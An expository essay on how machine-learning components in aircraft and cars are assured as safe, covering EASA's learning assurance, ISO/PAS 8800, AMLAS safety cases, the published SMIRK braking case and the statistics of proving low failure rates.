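DO-178C depends on tracing requirements to code, which nobody can do for a trained network. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that engineers may be unable to describe a network's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA defines this as the planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must also meet its requirements, work on data it was not trained on, and withstand disturbances.

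Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's version is a W, because the developer verifies the network twice, once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The steps are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a company wants to sell a camera for small aircraft, with a network that marks the runway on a display to help the pilot line up for landing.

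**Operational design domain.** The company starts by listing the conditions in which the network must work, with a range for each: distance to the runway, visibility, time of day and blur from vibration. It records them in a set of requirements and a table of parameters, and specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning review both documents. This step should prevent omissions. If nobody lists snow on the runway, nobody will collect pictures of it, and the network can pass every later test without having been trained or tested on any.

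**Data requirements.** Next, the company writes down what counts as good data, including where it comes from, how accurate the labels must be, and how closely the pictures must match the listed conditions. This document should prevent faults such as inconsistent labelling. If one contractor marks the painted threshold as the start of the runway and another marks the edge of the tarmac, the network may learn a position between the two.

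**Collection and preparation.** The company collects, labels and cleans the pictures, recording every source and change so that someone else can reproduce the final set from the originals. Without this record, a clean-up script might delete all the blurred pictures as errors without anyone noticing, although the camera will produce many of them in flight.

EASA suggests looking for gaps in the data by dividing the operational design domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Ten bands of distance, five approach angles, four times of day, four kinds of weather and three runway surfaces make 2,400 boxes. An empty box reveals a gap, but only in a condition that someone thought to list. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. It also accepts, based on the European research project MLEAP, that judging completeness requires a good deal of expert opinion.

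**Independent test data.** The company then splits the pictures into three sets: one to train the network, one to choose between versions of it (the "validation" set), and one to test the final choice. It records which set each picture went into. The split should prevent the network from passing the test by having memorized the pictures. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set allocated independently and sharing no data point with the others. A careless team could comply and still get a misleading test result, because two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. Keeping all the pictures from a flight in the same set would avoid this.

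**Planning the training.** Before training starts, the company records the network's architecture, the loss function, and the performance it must reach. A team that chose its measures afterwards could pick whichever made the network look best. EASA also asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how far the error in use can exceed the error seen in development. One classical bound, which EASA gives as an example, depends on the number of training examples n and on a measure d of how complex a pattern the model can fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

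√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For a very simple model with d = 10, trained on 10,000 pictures, the gap is at most 9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. For a network with d = 1,000,000, trained on a million pictures, the bound is 83 points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 120 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it suggests bounds based on testing, which don't depend on the network's complexity but need a large test set.

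**Training.** The company keeps the training curves, the validation results, and notes on any later changes to the network, such as *pruning* (removing connections to make it smaller). It must also show that it can repeat the process, because one version may score well while another, trained in the same way from a different random start, does not. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service, since the network in the aircraft would soon differ from the one in the records.

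**Verification of the trained model.** The company runs the network on the test set, checks how it responds to sensor noise, rare conditions inside the operational design domain, images from outside that domain, and inputs designed to fool it, and records all the results. These checks should catch a network that performs well on average but fails to detect the runway in a slightly noisy image. If the company changes the network after a bad result, it may need a new test set, because it has started to fit the network to the old one.

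**Conversion** prepares the trained network, which is probably on a large office computer, to run on the aircraft's hardware. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, change the file format, and perhaps store the numbers less precisely. The record lists each change and the difference in output that the company will tolerate. This step can introduce ordinary but serious faults, such as a rounding error that shifts where the network places the runway's edge, or a network that takes too long to produce an output. Existing guidance covers several kinds of chip, but EASA says that graphics processors, which developers commonly use for neural networks, need their own guidance.

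**Verification again.** Finally, the company repeats the tests on the converted network, including tests on the target hardware with the real sensors attached, and explains any differences. It should compare the two versions picture by picture, because both could get the same total score, with 100 pictures wrong out of 10,000, without sharing any errors. It then reviews all the checks to confirm that nobody skipped one.

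### The state of the European rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 9. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them.

Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also issued a third version of the concept paper for comment. According to EASA (2026), this draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a human user present.

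Manufacturers are also waiting for a more detailed industry standard on how to meet such rules. EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for European aviation, is preparing it with the engineering body SAE International as ED-324 and ARP6983. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that contain machine learning, and EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard of industrial best practice in this field. The committee sent out a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples should follow in mid-2027, along with a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

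### A stop sign in fog

ISO/PAS 8800, a comparable specification for AI in road vehicles, came out earlier, in December 2024. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies it to a network that finds traffic signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The order of work is much like EASA's, with safety requirements followed by data requirements, training, and verification on data assembled by people outside the development team. ISO/PAS 8800 puts more weight on reporting shortfalls. If the network meets its requirements in only part of its operating conditions, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then add other protection.

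The example starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers use this to derive a requirement that the network correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. They reason that the car doesn't need to recognise a sign in every frame because it captures many frames of each one. As with the mower's camera, though, the errors may fall in consecutive frames. A network that detects nineteen signs in every frame but misses the twentieth completely also meets the requirement, and the car would drive through that junction without stopping.

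Another requirement limits false alarms. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The author presumably means that the network should report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames. Read literally, the sentence also permits a network that reports a phantom sign in 99 frames out of 100. A reviewer would probably catch this, which is a reason to require review. If nobody did, the later steps could thoroughly verify the network against the wrong requirement.

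A team can complete a step in the process and still leave doubt, as the choice of data shows. The car will drive in Britain, but the roughly 52,000 pictures come from Germany. One data requirement is that all signs in the pictures be signs found on British roads, so the team removes those that aren't. This doesn't add the British signs that German roads lack, and the streets in the pictures are still German, with traffic on the right instead of the left. The pictures also come from a different camera, which the team accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. Each decision is reasonable, and because each is recorded, a critic can at least see exactly what to question.

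Hawkins also requires data samples to represent every viable combination of six features: rain, fog and glare at four settings each, and ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs at three each. That makes up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering them all for each of the 43 classes of sign in the data could take 74,304 pictures, more than the team has. The team finds too few pictures of heavy rain and makes up the shortfall with artificial ones. For its final check, EASA asks only for performance results that cover every *pair* of parameters, which would mean 183 pairs of settings for these six features. This is much more practical, but it could miss a failure that needs fog, low light and a damaged sign together. Hawkins's verification team adds some combinations of this kind by hand after talking to experts.

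The team wants to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. It adds artificial haze to pictures and finds that the chosen network maintains the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The haze setting is a parameter in image-processing software, so someone still has to work out how far a person could see through the equivalent fog.

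The team also saves effort by starting from a network taken from a self-driving truck's perception system, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. EASA would ask for a formal assessment before anyone reused a trained network this way, including whether its conditions of use match and whether it is adequately documented. Without this assessment, a carefully documented project could inherit faults from an undocumented one.

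### From completed activities to a failure rate

Suppose a team has done all of this and an inspector has checked every record. To conclude that the system rarely fails, the inspector must assume that the activities removed most of the faults and that the remaining ones rarely cause failures. The records support the first assumption better than the second.

A program fails when it meets the triggering conditions of one of its remaining faults. If these faults have separate triggers and the triggers occur r₁, r₂, … rₖ times per hour, the failure rate is approximately

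r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

A program with ten faults, each triggered once in 10 million hours, fails about once in a million hours. A program with a single fault that is triggered once in 1,000 hours fails a thousand times as often. Faults in real software differ this much in how often they are triggered. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied failures in the company's large software products and found that about a third of the faults were so obscure that a single installation would run for some 5,000 years, on average, before encountering one of them. A small minority of faults caused most of the failures. The number of faults found is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate unless someone also knows which ones are left.

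The number of faults at the start matters too. If reviews and tests catch 90 per cent of faults, a team that began with 100 has 10 left and a team that began with 1,000 has 100 left, even though both could file the same list of completed activities.

If a team followed DO-178C perfectly, its conventional software would do exactly what the requirements specified, but a team that followed ISO/PAS 8800 perfectly could still end up with a trained network that gets 5 per cent of frames wrong, because the requirement allows for that. The process cannot eliminate these errors, so the safety claim depends on how often they occur and whether they cluster.

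Process records are still essential for believing a measured error rate. An accuracy score of 99 per cent means little if the test pictures leaked into the training set, if the team tuned the network on them, or if the team tested a version that never went into the vehicle. Nobody can rule out these problems from the score alone. This is probably the best argument for learning assurance, though it shows only that the process supports measurement, not that it can replace it.

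### The older dispute over software

Software engineers were arguing about whether to trust a disciplined development process long before neural networks were used in aircraft. In "Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?" (2001), John McDermid of the University of York objected that safety standards prescribed more techniques as the integrity level rose, with little evidence that the techniques produced the intended failure rates. He wanted developers to produce evidence about the specific ways their software could cause harm.

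At about the same time, Andy German and Gavin Mooney reported on an analysis, done for the British Ministry of Defence, of software already approved for the C-130J transport aircraft. The analysts found no marked difference in quality between software developed to Level A and to Level B. The analysis covered only one aircraft, and fault counts do not translate directly into failure rates, as Adams's figures show. Even so, anyone who believes the extra work at Level A makes software measurably better would have expected a difference.

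In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies took a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems*. It recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim about a system and provide evidence for it, and it did not accept a good process as sufficient evidence. The committee acknowledged aviation's good record but was unsure how much the standards had contributed to it. Companies that submit to strict certification also tend to have cautious engineers and managers who listen to them, and this safety culture might matter more than any individual objective in the standards. If so, a company that copied the paperwork without the culture might not achieve the same safety. The committee did regard a rigorous process as necessary, partly because without one nobody can be sure that the evidence describes the system in use.

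DO-178C lists objectives but does not explain how meeting them makes software safe enough. Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA, reconstructed the missing argument in work published in stages from 2012. Much of his argument depends on assumptions about work done elsewhere, above all that the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft have given the software the right requirements. That assumption failed in the 737 MAX crashes.

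Holloway's work gives defenders some support. He found an argument in the standard that others could write down and examine, so the standard is more than a collection of habits. Defenders can also reply to McDermid that a regulator has to decide before an aircraft carries passengers, when there is no service record and no affordable amount of testing could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The regulator can, however, check whether a company traced its requirements and tested its code. Few people would agree to fly on airliners developed without these checks, and critics have not shown that such airliners would be as safe.

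This reply is much stronger for conventional software than for trained networks. Defenders of DO-178C can point to a good record over decades of flights, even if its cause is uncertain. Learning assurance has almost no record of its own, and the DO-178C record offers the least support for its most distinctive steps, such as judging whether a set of pictures is complete.

EASA has reached a similar conclusion. At first, it will accept networks trained on labelled data only in applications where no learned part is rated Level A or B, or the equivalent in air traffic control. It will start with only Level D for networks trained without labels. EASA says this is because there is still little operating experience with the guidance, and there is no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. For now, EASA would reject the runway camera's network if its failure could bring down the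 aircraft, even if every record were in order.

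## The case for an explicit safety argument

Even if every record for the runway camera is in order, an inspector still has to work out what the records show about safety. For example, a certificate might confirm that the people who labelled the pictures took a two-day course. The course makes flying safer only if trained labellers make fewer mistakes, if fewer mistakes make the test results more trustworthy, and if those results support a claim about how often the network misses a runway. People who favour explicit safety arguments want developers to write this reasoning down, because they think an activity is evidence only when someone states which claim it supports and why.

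Developers set out that reasoning in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". It has to be comprehensible because many of its readers, such as regulators, didn't build the system and may want to dispute the developers' reasoning.

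### A safety case for one claim

Suppose the maker of the robot mower claims that the blade will stop before a running child reaches it. The network recognises a child 3 metres away within 0.3 seconds, and the blade then stops within 0.5 seconds. The mower moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the maker assumes that a child runs at no more than 3 metres per second, so the gap closes at 3.5 metres per second at most. In the 0.8 seconds it can take the blade to stop, the gap shrinks by at most 2.8 metres, which leaves at least 20 centimetres.

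| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The blade stops before a running child reaches it |
| Context | Dry, fenced lawns in daylight |
| Argument | The gap closes by less than 3 metres while the mower reacts |
| Claim about the network | It recognises a child 3 metres away within 0.3 seconds |
| Evidence | Results from 4,000 test videos |
| Claim about the brake | The blade stops within 0.5 seconds |
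| Evidence | Timings from 50 mowers |
| Assumption | A child runs at no more than 3 metres per second |

Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of shapes and arrows for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. The labelling certificate would go beneath the test videos, as a reason to trust their labels.

A critic can now see which assumption to challenge. A seven-year-old chasing a ball may run at 4 metres per second, in which case the gap closes by 3.6 metres in 0.8 seconds and the child reaches a blade that is still turning. More test videos and timings would not have exposed the problem, because both sets of results are correct. The mistake is an assumption that the maker might never have written down without being asked.

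### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case around a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues divide it into six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). At each stage, developers collect records and use them to fill in a template argument.

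| Stage | Claim | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, component and environment; list of requirements |
| Safety requirements | The requirements written for the model capture what the wider system needs | Expert reviews or simulation results |
| Data management | The data are good enough to develop and check the model | Data requirements and reasons for them; log of how the team produced the data; validation results |
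| Model learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it passes the team's own tests | Development log; internal test results |
| Model verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Independent test results; reasons for the choice of data; any formal proofs |
| Model deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Log of assumptions; check of the hardware and software; integration tests |

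Scoping comes first because a model's safety depends on where people use it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. The predictions depend heavily on each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand for beds. A team that applied AMLAS to the "AI Clinician", a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, found scoping especially hard. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would count as unsafe before anyone could write a requirement.

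The scoping argument also contains an explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified the right safety requirements. Holloway found that DO-178C depends on the same assumption. AMLAS still depends on it too, but a reader can at least find the assumption on the first page.

At the requirements stage, engineers translate physical needs into quantities they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use the stop-sign detector that also serves as the worked example for ISO/PAS 8800. The car needs each sign located to within 1.2 metres of its true position, but the detector only draws boxes on an image and does not measure distances in metres. The team therefore requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and has to show that a network with this score also satisfies the limits on missed signs, false alarms and position. This is hard to show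 from one score, because a network can offset poor positioning with few false alarms. A careful reader would want to see the calculation linking the score to those limits before any test result.

The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For balance, the example calls for equal numbers of each road sign. The team discards some of the plentiful speed-limit signs and merges the rare warnings about particular animals into one class, so the network cannot tell a deer warning from a cattle warning. That may be harmless if the car slows down for both, but the safety case should explain why.

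Training produces many candidate models that meet the requirements. The team plots each model's missed signs against its false alarms, picks a model that no other candidate beats on both, and records why it preferred that compromise.

Verification and deployment work much as they do in learning assurance. Independent testers check the model on a set of pictures chosen to include difficult ones, and engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer. Under AMLAS, the team can also use a mathematical proof that small changes to a picture won't change the output, if the network is small enough. The team also plans how to monitor the component in service.

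AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It was not designed for large language models, whose developers have started to write their own safety cases. Paterson and colleagues also leave some central questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

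Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that responds to pedestrians, along with the code and 185 gigabytes of images and annotations. They believe it is the first peer-reviewed account of a complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

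The developers kept the braking system's operational design domain as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, part of what the developers call the safety cage, compresses the relevant piece of the image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is poor for objects unlike those in the network's training images, so the cage rejects any object with a large reconstruction error. If the first network classifies the object as a pedestrian and the cage accepts it, the car brakes at full power.

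The developers identified two hazards, which were missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" when no pedestrian is there. They judged that a driver could often still brake for a missed pedestrian but could do nothing about sudden ghost braking. They used these hazards to write requirements for the network, including that it identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy. They took the 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in their own tests. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions, so the safety case can show that SMIRK met its requirement but not that the requirement was strict enough.

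The data came from simulations of eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios. The network trained on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman. A separate team then verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in the training pictures.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
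| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the cage, the network produces too many false detections. The cage solves this by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids that the testers put in the car's path, but it also rejects many real people. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement.

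SMIRK's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the bottom row of the results table uses a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's result of 2.3 per cent is within the table's limit but fails the written requirement. This discrepancy remained even though the project formally inspected its requirements and employed independent testers.

The results for individual figures are more worrying. Adding the cage caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. Each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images at that range, so the system missed him in about 8 per cent of them, above the 7 per cent limit. Presumably his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training pictures. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK stays within the limits for them, but it did far worse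 with the worker at close range. The cage also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could stop the car from braking at all.

In the full driving tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 metres per second to 15.99 before hitting her. The car had about a second before impact. A car braking hard would normally lose several metres per second in that time, so a reviewer should ask why this one barely slowed. Both scenarios counted as passes because SMIRK met the requirement, which was to brake when a collision was imminent.

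Borg and colleagues report other limits. They did not systematically analyse how the case would carry over to a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what someone has put there, so the network saw very little variety in non-pedestrian objects. All the human figures had one radar signature and all the simple shapes had another, which may have affected the driving tests. The system also detects people less reliably when they are partly outside the camera's view, and with the cage it missed more than a fifth of them.

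SMIRK is therefore mixed evidence for the value of safety cases. Its argument contains errors that inspection and independent testing failed to catch, but an outsider can find them with a calculator because the developers published each requirement next to the result that is supposed to satisfy it.

### Adding a number and sorting the evidence

SMIRK's requirements show what can happen when nobody connects a test threshold to an acceptable level of risk. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) build on their earlier proposal to split the top claim in two. The first claim is that the component meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence. The second is that measures throughout the lifecycle have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. Developers need the second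 claim because a target can be lenient. For example, a warning light that often fails may still be better than no light, so a low target would be defensible, but meeting it would not excuse a maker who could easily have built a better light.

They illustrate the numerical branch with another stop-sign detector. It may wrongly report that there is no sign, without warning that it might be mistaken, in at most 0.2 per cent of cases, and the developers want 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this target. They test it on 100,000 pictures of stop signs. A detector exactly at the limit would make 200 such misses on average, and would make 148 or fewer in only about one in 10,000 such tests. The developers can therefore claim success if they count no more than 148 misses.

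This calculation assumes that the car always drives where the test pictures came from, which in the example is Germany. If p is the failure rate that the tests support and q is the share of use outside those conditions, the developers cautiously assume that the detector fails every time it is outside them. The overall failure rate is then at most

p × (1 − q) + q

With q at 0.05 per cent, p can be at most 0.15 per cent. Protection during operation restores some of the margin. Kläs and colleagues assume that another part of the system catches at least 30 per cent of the detector's failures, and that a GPS check notices most trips across the border. Wrong labels reduce the margin, because the detector's failure to spot a stop sign can go uncounted if the picture is labelled "no sign".

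| What the argument includes | Highest p allowed | With 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the tested conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Failures caught during operation | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

One wrong label in a thousand uses up half of the original allowance. With testing alone, the detector would then have to miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. Kläs and colleagues report that in most real projects, making the labels accurate enough to ignore this effect would cost far more than is reasonable, so they include label errors in the calculation.

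The failure-rate calculation requires test pictures that represent ordinary driving, but verifiers following AMLAS should gather an unusually large number of hard cases. A detector that missed 300 signs in a set of mostly foggy pictures might miss only 50 in a typical set of the same size. A team that wants both a failure rate and a thorough search for weaknesses therefore needs two test sets, or one set with a record of how common each kind of scene is on the road.

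In "A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning" (2022), the safety engineer Simon Burton proposed sorting evidence by how it relates to the causes of a failure. In his account, some condition in the world triggers a weakness in the model, the model gives a wrong output, and the rest of the system fails to stop that output from causing harm. He distinguishes four kinds of evidence: evidence of how often the model fails, evidence about the weaknesses that make it fail, evidence that measures taken during development reduce those weaknesses, and evidence that measures during operation keep errors from causing harm.

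In SMIRK, the overall miss rate measures failures, and the separate results for children and half-visible people help identify weaknesses. The inspections of the data requirements were a development measure, and the safety cage is an operational one. Burton's model makes it easier to see that Borg and colleagues can show they held the inspections but have no measurement of how much the inspections reduced any weakness in the network. They did measure the cage's effect, so we know that it rejected the construction worker.

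### A safety case required by law

The United Nations driving rules of June 2026, Global Technical Regulation 26 and Regulation 185, legally require a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system poses no unreasonable risk and meets the careful-driver standard.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning established procedures for finding hazards, deciding how to handle them and controlling design changes. Auditors examine these procedures because a badly run company may change the vehicle's design until even a good safety argument no longer describes what it builds. This part of the rules closely resembles learning assurance, but the manufacturer must also explain what its procedures and test results prove about the vehicle.

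Tests can take place on a track, on public roads or in simulation, but the manufacturer has to show that the methods it relies on are credible. That would be hard to show for SMIRK, because all its evidence comes from one simulator. Borg and colleagues had earlier found that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators. A manufacturer might address this by repeating some of the simulated scenarios on a track and comparing where the car stops.

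Manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles after sale and report safety problems to the authorities. The rules also forbid the system from learning in the vehicle, much as EASA does for aircraft. Manufacturers can still use what their vehicles encounter to train a new version, but they have to make and assess the change themselves.

The law can require a safety argument more easily than it can ensure that the argument is good. The rules contain no formula for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, so much depends on who reads the safety case and whether anyone outside the company reads it before the vehicle goes on sale.

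### Writing to a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Their writers start from the claim that the system is safe and then look for support, which they will usually find because almost any system passes many tests. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, since people who look for a fault are more likely to find one.

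The worst example of what she feared was the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft in September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot air duct. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left many hazards unresolved without making this clear to its customer, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports.

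Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", make them short and easy to understand, and have them written in-house instead of by consultants. Machine learning makes this sensible advice harder to follow. Borg and colleagues produced a large case for a system that meets one pedestrian at a time on an empty road, and a case for a city taxi would be far larger. They also found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Largely removing the links between partners and their contributions allowed the project to continue, but made it harder to tell who vouched for each part of the argument.

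A further objection concerns how confident a regulator should be in the conclusion of a 300-page argument. Some researchers assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine the probabilities into one figure. In 2017 Holloway and his NASA colleague Patrick Graydon showed that the proposed methods can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them would produce trustworthy figures in practice.

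The 99.99 per cent in the stop-sign example doesn't settle the matter either, because it accounts only for random variation in the choice of test pictures. Nobody has a good way to calculate the chance that the pictures misrepresent German roads, but if it is 5 per cent, confidence in the argument's conclusion can't exceed about 95 per cent, however many pictures the team adds.

### Looking for defeaters

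Many defenders of safety cases accept Leveson's point and make the hostile search part of the case. They ask reviewers to look for *defeaters*, reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. A defeater can concern a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from evidence to claim. For the mower, a reviewer might object that older children run faster than 3 metres per second, that the 50 mowers in the brake test all had new blades, or that quick recognition in test videos is weak evidence that the mower would quickly recognise a child who comes out from behind a bush. The maker has to answer each objection with evidence, change the design, or state the remaining doubt in the case.

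In 2013 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed basing confidence on how many of the known defeaters a developer has eliminated. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to "Assurance 2.0", their 2020 proposal for more rigorous safety cases. Neither approach requires a single probability for the whole argument. A regulator who reads "We have no evidence about children over six" can decide whether to forbid the mower near schools, which would be difficult given only a statement of 93 per cent confidence.

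A search of this kind would probably have helped SMIRK. Someone assigned to attack the safety cage would soon have asked whether it ever mistakes a person for a strange object, and if so, which people it mistakes, and the test results already contained the answer. In the Nimrod case, an adviser who had to list reasons for doubt would at least have had to read the reports.

Engineers who have spent three years on a detector and need to ship it in June are poorly placed to look for reasons to stop, so reviewers should come from outside the project and have enough time to examine the system and the authority to delay its release. Even good reviewers can only raise doubts that occur to them. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that used AMLAS for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. At the design stage, the team missed the hazard that the system could correctly report cancer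 but mark too little of the affected tissue, and discovered it only during deployment.

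## The case for measured outcomes

Nobody on the team had thought of the hazard in the prostate-cancer system before it turned up in use. People who would rather judge safety by measured outcomes say the main advantage of their approach is that a count of failures includes the ones no reviewer anticipated. They also point out that people can measure directly how often a harm happens, and they regard training records and safety arguments as only forecasts. If two developers submit equally thorough safety cases and one company's vehicles then injure five times as many people per mile on the same streets, the injury rates show that its system was riskier.

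### Counting failure-free demands

Suppose a detector fails on each demand with probability p, and that the demands are independent, so a miss on one makes a miss on the next no more likely. The detector gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a detector with failure rate p would get through the whole run only one time in 20:

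(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top is about −3 and, for small p, the bottom is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To meet the operator's collision target, the shuttle's detector may miss no more than 5 pedestrians in 100,000 demands. If it completes 3 / 0.00005 = 60,000 demands without a miss, the operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is within that limit. This means that a detector worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in 20. The probability that this particular detector is within the limit may differ from 95 per cent, because it also depends on how many of the detectors people submit are bad.

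One miss doesn't rule out the claim, but the tester then needs a longer run. It must be long enough that a borderline detector would have only a 5% chance of missing at most once.

| Misses in the test | Demands needed | For the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 126,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 210,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 339,000 |

The team has to choose its row before testing. If it plans for 60,000 demands and extends the test to 95,000 only after seeing a miss, a borderline detector has two chances to pass and does so about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

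Good detectors can also fail the zero-miss test. A detector with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit still has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one person in 60,000 demands. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a detector much better than the limit requires, or pay for a longer test that allows a few misses.

Test demands can easily fail to be independent. Sixty thousand video frames of the same ten pedestrians are much closer to ten independent demands than to 60,000. The demands also have to occur in the same proportions as in real use, or the measured failure rate won't be the rate for the campus where the system is used.

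### Where testing runs out

On the campus, a pedestrian steps out about once in every 1,000 hours of driving, so observing 60,000 of these demands would take 60 million hours. The operator's fifty shuttles drive a total of 200,000 hours a year, so they would need 300 years. The operator could instead stage the demands with dummies on a test track. At twelve an hour, this would take 5,000 hours, which is practical, but the operator would then have to show that a dummy on a rail is as hard to recognise as a real pedestrian, such as a nurse looking at her phone.

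For airliners, even staging doesn't help. Showing that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours takes three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could statistically measure such high reliability in life-critical software. They also examined two apparent solutions. *Reliability growth models*, which project a trend from the faults a team has already fixed, still needed far too much testing. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote would help greatly if the programs failed independently. But nobody can assume that they do, and checking by experiment takes as much testing as measuring the software's reliability directly.

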